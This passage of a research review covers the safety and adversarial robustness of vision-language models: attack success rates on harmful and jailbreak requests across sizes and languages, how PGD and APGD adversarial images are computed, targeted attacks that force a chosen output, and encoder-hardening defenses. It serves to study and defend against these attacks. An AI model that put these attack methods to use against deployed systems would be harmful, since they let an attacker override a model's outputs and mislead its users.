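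Increasing model size also helped more in English and Chinese. Between the smallest and largest Qwen3-VL models tested, the proportional reduction in attack success was 13.5 percentage points greater in these two languages according to GPT-5, but only 5.5 points greater according to Qwen-Guard. Results for larger models make the pattern even less certain. When the harm was in the text, Qwen3-VL-32B had an attack success rate of 14.3% in English and Chinese and 34.7% in the other languages, a gap of about 20 points. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the gap was less than three points, smaller than the average for the 3B and 7B models of its generation. So greater size doesn't necessarily widen the gap between languages, and how the developers trained each model probably matters more.

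Over-refusal remained rare. The Qwen3-VL models refused about 1.4% of harmless requests in English and Chinese and 1.5% in the other languages, compared with 0.7% and 1.2% for Qwen2-VL.

### What else changes with size

The training of each Qwen3-VL model depends partly on its size. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes an extra stage that trains the "lightweight" models on the outputs of stronger ones, using only text. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the team also removes questions that the model being trained already answers correctly more than 90% of the time, so the 2B and 32B models train on different questions. The vision encoder has 0.3 billion parameters in the 2B and 4B models and 0.4 billion in the others.

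Any of these differences could affect accuracy or refusals. The encoder does not seem to be the main cause of the reversals that Saxena and colleagues found, since 72% of them occurred between models with encoders of the same size. In the InternVL3.5 reversals where the encoders differed, the model that did worse had an encoder about twenty times larger. Differences in safety training are harder to check because developers publish much less about it. A larger model might refuse more because it recognizes harm better, or because it received more or better safety data.

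LLaVA-1.5, whose 7B and 13B versions had the same image training, comes closest to a controlled comparison. In the meme benchmark, the 13B model gave harmful answers to 69.1% of harmful requests and the 7B model to 75.4%. Without the memes, the rates were 30.7% and 31.1%. The 13B version of its successor, LLaVA-1.6, gave fewer harmful answers than the 7B version with memes (55.1% compared with 66.4%) but slightly more without them (39.5% compared with 35.8%). These differences are much smaller than those within the Qwen2.5-VL family, but the LLaVA models are also closer to each other in size.

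Even the two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 start from different language models, the 7B and 13B versions of Vicuna. In Zong and colleagues' jailbreak tests, the 13B Vicuna was much safer than the 7B, but image training removed most of that advantage. Because LLaVA received no safety training of its own, comparing its two sizes can't show whether larger models learn more from such training. Other evidence on this question is mixed. SPA-VL's preference training gave the 13B model no consistent advantage over the 7B, but when Yao and colleagues trained several sizes of Qwen3-VL on the same rewards, the larger models exploited the rewards less.

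A better experiment would train models of several sizes from scratch with one published recipe, including the safety data. Saxena and colleagues recommend such a study of accuracy for future work. A study of refusals would also need to report how often models of each size complete harmless tasks, so that readers do not mistake a weak model for a safe one.

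## Corrupted and adversarial images: language model size, vision encoder and training

On altered images, the size of the language model matters much less than the vision encoder's training. The 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA both lose most of their captioning ability under a strong attack, but an encoder trained on adversarial images from the start preserves a good part of it. Instruction tuning on adversarial images adds a smaller benefit, and only when the encoder is already robust. There is little evidence on RLHF, and most of it is indirect.

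### How an attacker computes an adversarial image

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights, as anyone does with an open model. Training uses gradients to find how each weight should change to lower the loss. The attacker computes gradients for the pixels instead, and looks for the small change $\delta$ that raises the loss most:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

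Here $x$ is the image, $f$ the model and $y$ the correct answer. The bound $\varepsilon$ limits how much any single color value can change. Color values usually run from 0 to 255, so a bound of 8/255 lets a value of 120 become anything from 112 to 128, a change people often can't see.

The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps:

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big[x_k + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x_k), y)\big)\big]$$

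Each step moves every color value by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ returns any value outside the bound to within it. FGSM, a weaker attack, takes one step. Auto-PGD (APGD) is stronger because it adjusts the step size during the attack. All three search for an image that makes the model fail, so a high score under attack can mean that the model is robust or that the search failed.

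### Vicuna 7B and 13B behind the same encoder

Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, compared two LLaVA models that use the same CLIP encoder and resolution but different language models, Vicuna 7B and Vicuna 13B. They attacked each model separately on 1,000 examples per test. The table shows scores on clean images and after 100 steps of APGD with a bound of 8/255. The caption scores are CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption's wording matches several human-written ones and can exceed 100. The other scores are accuracies in percent.

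| Test | 7B: clean → attacked | 13B: clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 119.0 → 12.5 | 123.7 → 7.0 |
| Flickr30k captions | 77.2 → 7.2 | 77.6 → 4.4 |
| OK-VQA questions | 59.2 → 15.7 | 62.9 → 23.1 |
| TextVQA questions | 36.7 → 8.1 | 40.0 → 10.5 |
| VizWiz questions | 39.9 → 9.3 | 41.2 → 7.5 |
| VQAv2 questions | 70.0 → 26.7 | 75.4 → 33.6 |

The larger model did worse on both captioning tests and better on three of the four question sets. These mixed results support Bhagwatkar and colleagues' conclusion that a larger language model does not seem to make the system more robust.

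The 13B model's leads on questions are also less reliable than they appear. On VizWiz, the 7B model scored 22.9% with a bound of 4/255, 9.3% with 8/255 and 27.5% with 16/255. A larger bound allows every image change that a smaller one does, so a perfect search for the most damaging change would never produce a higher score at a larger bound. These swings must therefore come largely from the search, and they are bigger than any of the 13B model's leads. The results for 4/255 and 16/255 can't show whether those leads are real, because the 13B figures under PGD and APGD mostly match the 7B ones exactly, apparently through a copying error.

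A stronger attack removes the remaining accuracy. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B at the same bound. Under a single APGD attack, it scored 26.3% on VQAv2, almost exactly what Bhagwatkar and colleagues found. The score fell to zero under an ensemble attack, which tries several reference answers and repeats the attack at higher numerical precision on the examples that survived. They didn't run the ensemble attack on the 13B model, but its score of 33.6% may fall just as far.

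Size may help more when the attacker doesn't know the exact prompt. Bhagwatkar and colleagues added a sentence to the captioning prompt warning that someone might have altered the image. Under APGD, the COCO score rose from 12.5 to 91.5 for the 7B model and from 7.0 to 113.5 for the 13B. A string of random characters worked about as well (94.6 and 111.7), so the warning's meaning can't explain the gains. More likely, the attack is fitted to one prompt, and any change of wording disrupts it. The 13B model recovered more of its clean score, but Malik and colleagues found that such prompts bring only marginal gains against the ensemble attack.

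Comparisons between model families are even weaker evidence about the effect of size. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, attacked LLaVA-1.5-13B and the smaller Llama 3.2 Vision with PGD. Llama lost less accuracy, but it also scored lower before the attack, and the two models differ in architecture and training.

### Why the encoder matters more

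Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts the encoder's output, so a language model of any size receives false information about the image. Malik and colleagues measured this damage by comparing the vectors that enter the language model for the same image before and after an attack. For LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, the average cosine similarity between them was only 0.53. With a robust encoder and adversarial instruction tuning, it was about 0.95.

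Adding random noise to the attacked image raised the similarity for ordinary CLIP from 0.53 to 0.71 and restored much of the model's performance, while performance on clean images fell little. The attack evidently depends on a precise pattern that noise breaks up. The defense held even when the attacker averaged over many noisy copies of the image, but Malik and colleagues say it doesn't extend to an attacker who knows and adapts to everything the user does.

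Switching to another ordinary encoder does not solve the problem. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tried SigLIP, which resembles CLIP, and two encoders trained on images without captions. Under APGD at 8/255, COCO scores were between 2 and 7 with all four encoders, including CLIP. Adding a second encoder is not a reliable defense either. They built a model that used both CLIP and DINOv2, then altered only the copy of the image that went to DINOv2. The COCO score fell from 113.8 to 6.0, although CLIP still received the clean image. With SigLIP as the second encoder, the score fell from 125.9 to 25.2.

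On MultiTrust-X, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, two models with unusually large vision encoders stood out for adversarial robustness. InternVL-Chat scored 55 and CogVLM 53, compared with 28 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 31 for LLaVA-1.5-13B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that attack images computed on a different network work less well against these encoders. Scores from such transferred attacks are weaker evidence of robustness than scores from a white-box attack on each model would be.

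### Hardening an existing encoder

Adversarial training is the main defense. During training, developers attack the network at every step and train it to respond correctly to the attacked images. FARE applies this to a finished CLIP encoder, using the images of ImageNet, a standard classification dataset. It needs no labels, because the target is the original encoder's own output for the clean image:

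$$\min_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \big\|g(x+\delta) - g_0(x)\big\|^2\right]$$

Here $g_0$ is the original CLIP encoder and $g$ is the new one. Because $g$ stays close to $g_0$, developers can use $g$ in an already trained LLaVA without retraining the language model. Sim-CLIP has the same goal and compares the encoder's outputs for the clean and altered versions of an image.

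In MultiTrust-X, replacing LLaVA-1.5-7B's vision encoder with FARE raised adversarial robustness from 28.45 to 75.00, and Sim-CLIP raised it to 76.42. No safety or hallucination treatment on the same benchmark came close to these scores. Inherent truthfulness fell from 54.06 to 45.56 with FARE and to 45.29 with Sim-CLIP. The benchmark's mismatched baseline for the untreated model probably explains some of this drop, but FARE also scores 5.5 to 7 points below VCD, ECSO and ETA, which don't change the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to less detailed visual features.

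The hardened encoders also did worse on unusual images that had not been attacked, such as paintings and sensor images. FARE scored 63.9 and Sim-CLIP 64.5 on this part of the benchmark, about ten points below the untreated model and the three treatments that don't change the weights. Training against tiny adversarial changes therefore did not make the model robust in general.

A likely reason is that ImageNet is too narrow. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested the FARE encoder by itself on clean photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 70.8%, compared with 75.5% for the original CLIP. On ObjectNet, another classification test, FARE scored 43.9% and CLIP 68.9%. They suspect that short fine-tuning on ImageNet makes the encoder overfit to that dataset.

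### Robust encoders trained from the start

Wang and colleagues therefore trained a new CLIP-style encoder, ΔCLIP, on adversarial images from the beginning. It learned to match altered web images with their captions, and it saw more than five billion examples. They built two kinds of LLaVA with it. ΔLLaVA had ordinary instruction tuning. Δ²LLaVA had adversarial instruction tuning, which uses the usual instructions and answers but attacks each image first:

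$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,q,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x+\delta,\, q)\right]$$

This is the ordinary SFT loss, except that an attacker picks the worst version of the image before each update. If the example answer says that a traffic light is red, the attacker looks for the image change that makes "red" least probable, and the model then learns to answer "red" anyway.

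The table gives the results with a bound of 8/255. The version of Δ²LLaVA shown was trained against attacks of the same strength.

| Model | COCO captions: clean / attacked | VQAv2 questions: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with ordinary CLIP | 121.7 / 2.6 | 71.5 / 0.0 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 106.8 / 30.4 | 66.4 / 20.7 |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 / 76.4 | 74.8 / 41.1 |
| Δ²LLaVA | 108.6 / 81.3 | 69.5 / 52.4 |

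Most of the robustness comes from the encoder. Replacing ordinary CLIP with ΔCLIP added 74 points on attacked COCO images and 41 on attacked VQAv2 images, with almost no loss on clean ones. Adversarial instruction tuning then added 5 points on attacked COCO and 11 on attacked VQAv2, but lowered the clean scores by 11.5 and 5.3. A version trained against weaker attacks, with a bound of 4/255, gained about 3 points on each test and lost fewer on clean images.

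Each step changes more than one thing. ΔCLIP is larger than the CLIP and FARE encoders in the table, takes higher-resolution images and was trained on different data. In the second step, Wang and colleagues kept training the encoder at a low learning rate, whereas the usual LLaVA recipe freezes it. They also used LoRA to save computation.

They also tested targeted attacks, which try to make the model print a chosen sentence, such as advice to sell one's stocks. With a bound of 4/255, all 60 attempts succeeded against ordinary LLaVA and none against the robust versions. At 16/255, 65% succeeded against LLaVA with FARE and 3.3% against Δ²LLaVA. At the lower bound, the FARE model's captions of the attacked images averaged a CIDEr score of 80, compared with 108 for Δ²LLaVA, so it sometimes avoided the chosen sentence but described the picture badly.

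### Separating encoder size from encoder training

Malik and colleagues removed the largest of these confounds. Their main robust encoder, AdvXLCLIP-L, has the same architecture and size as LLaVA's CLIP, and they retrained FARE and Sim-CLIP at the same resolution. AdvXLCLIP-L was trained on adversarial web images and their captions, much like ΔCLIP. The table gives averages over two captioning tests and four question sets, both on clean images and under the ensemble attack at 8/255. All the models use Vicuna 7B.

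| Encoder | Instruction tuning | Captions: clean / attacked | Questions: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ordinary | 100.3 / 1.1 | 54.6 / 0 |
| CLIP | adversarial | 54.8 / below 1 | 36.6 / below 1 |
| FARE | ordinary | 87.6 / 13.0 | 48.5 / 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP | ordinary | 85.6 / 11.2 | 46.4 / 13.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | ordinary | 96.1 / 41.6 | 51.9 / 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | adversarial | 92.1 / 43.5 | 49.4 / 30.2 |

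At equal size, AdvXLCLIP-L beat FARE by 28.5 points on captioning attacked images and by 11.7 on answering questions about them. It also did better on clean images. Malik and colleagues attribute the gap to the requirement that FARE and Sim-CLIP stay close to the original CLIP. The training data also differed in amount and variety, so the requirement may not be the only cause.

A larger encoder helped much less. AdvXLCLIP-H, which had the same kind of training, averaged 44.2 when captioning attacked images, less than three points above the L version. Malik and colleagues also tested the H encoder after further adversarial training on ImageNet. Its score fell to 32.9 on attacked images, and from 100.0 to 82.9 on clean ones. A larger encoder can therefore be less robust than a smaller one with better training, which is further evidence against narrow fine-tuning on ImageNet.

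Adversarial instruction tuning made the CLIP-based model much worse on clean images and no better under attack. Wang and colleagues got the same result with ordinary CLIP and describe it as a completely crashed model. The language model apparently can't learn to answer correctly when an attacker can turn the image vectors into almost anything. With the robust encoder, the same tuning raised scores under attack by 1.9 points on captioning and 4.3 on question answering.

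Malik and colleagues recommend freezing the encoder during adversarial instruction tuning, because they found that updating it reduced the attacked caption score from 43.5 to 35.1. Δ²LLaVA, however, gained robustness while training its encoder at a low learning rate. The learning rate may explain the difference, or Δ²LLaVA might have done even better with a frozen encoder.

Robust encoders do not necessarily cause many more hallucinations. On POPE, Malik and colleagues report average F1 scores of 86.4 for ordinary CLIP, 77.1 for FARE, 83.4 for AdvXLCLIP-L and 84.8 after adversarial tuning. Wang and colleagues report 85.9 for CLIP, 77.8 for FARE and 84.8 for ΔLLaVA. Malik and colleagues write that robustness training improves the model's recognition of what is in the image, but this holds only in comparison with other robust models, because ordinary CLIP scores highest in both studies.

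Most of the evidence on robust encoders comes from LLaVA-1.5. Malik and colleagues also tested AdvXLCLIP-L in OpenFlamingo-7B, which has a different language model and a different connection between it and the encoder. AdvXLCLIP-L again did better than CLIP and FARE. Newer work still treats the encoder as the weak point. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) again tests LLaVA with different CLIP encoders in place of the original, and *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) describes gaining robustness efficiently without losing accuracy on clean images as an open problem.

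### Noise, blur and other ordinary damage

Most corrupted images result from poor light, bad focus or noisy sensors, not from deliberate attempts to mislead a model. Tu and colleagues had vision-language models caption COCO photographs with added noise, blur, or altered contrast or brightness, and averaged the results over three levels of severity. Every model used the same CLIP encoder.

| Backbone and tuning | Clean | Corrupted | Loss in points | Loss (%) |
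|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, full | 59.2 | 48.6 | 10.6 | 17.9 |
| Vicuna-7B, full | 57.5 | 46.0 | 11.5 | 20.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, full | 65.1 | 54.6 | 10.5 | 16.1 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-7B, full | 57.4 | 47.5 | 9.9 | 17.2 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, LoRA | 52.0 | 43.2 | 8.8 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat-7B, LoRA | 43.4 | 33.8 | 9.6 | 22.1 |

These corruptions, some of them severe, do far less harm than an adversarial change that a person might not notice. In all three pairs, the model with a chat-tuned backbone lost more in percentage terms than the one with a plain backbone. The difference is small in two of the pairs, and in the fully fine-tuned LLaMA-2 pair the plain model lost more points. Tu and colleagues say that both fully fine-tuned chat models lost more than both models built on plain backbones, but LLaMA-2-Chat's loss of 17.2% is smaller than LLaMA's 17.9%.

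CIDEr also depends on style. A chat-tuned model may word its captions less like the short human references, which would lower its clean score and make the same loss in points a larger percentage. With only one training run per model, the table is weak evidence that chat tuning makes a model less robust to ordinary image corruption.

Size made no difference on MultiTrust-X's tests with paintings, sensor images and other unusual inputs. LLaVA-1.5 scored 74.12 at 7B and 74.13 at 13B.

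### Preference training and robustness

Direct tests of how RLHF changes robustness to altered images are hard to find. MultiTrust-X provides some indirect evidence because it includes several models with preference training. LLaVA-RLHF, which was trained on human comparisons, scored about 32 for adversarial robustness, compared with 28 and 31 for the two LLaVA-1.5 models. Its instruction data also differs from theirs, so this small lead may have nothing to do with human feedback.

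The versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on AI preferences are easier to compare. SPA-VL's DPO model scored 29.6 and RLAIF-V scored 37.3, while VCD, ECSO and ETA, which require no training, scored between 29.8 and 32.1. VLGuard, which uses no preference data, scored 34.4. RLAIF-V's gain of five to eight points is the largest, but a hardened encoder adds more than 40. On unusual inputs, RLAIF-V scored three to five points lower than the three methods that require no training.

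Tu and colleagues' corruption test doesn't show that RLHF in particular causes the gap between chat-tuned models and their counterparts without chat tuning, either. After full fine-tuning, that gap was larger for Vicuna, which had no RLHF, than for LLaMA-2-Chat.

Preference training could improve robustness more if developers applied it to the encoder. AdPO, a method from 2025, trains the encoder to favor correct outputs for clean images and reject the outputs that adversarial images produce, without humans judging the answers. In Malik and colleagues' comparison, AdPO did better than FARE on clean and attacked images, but both remained similarly weak under the ensemble attack.
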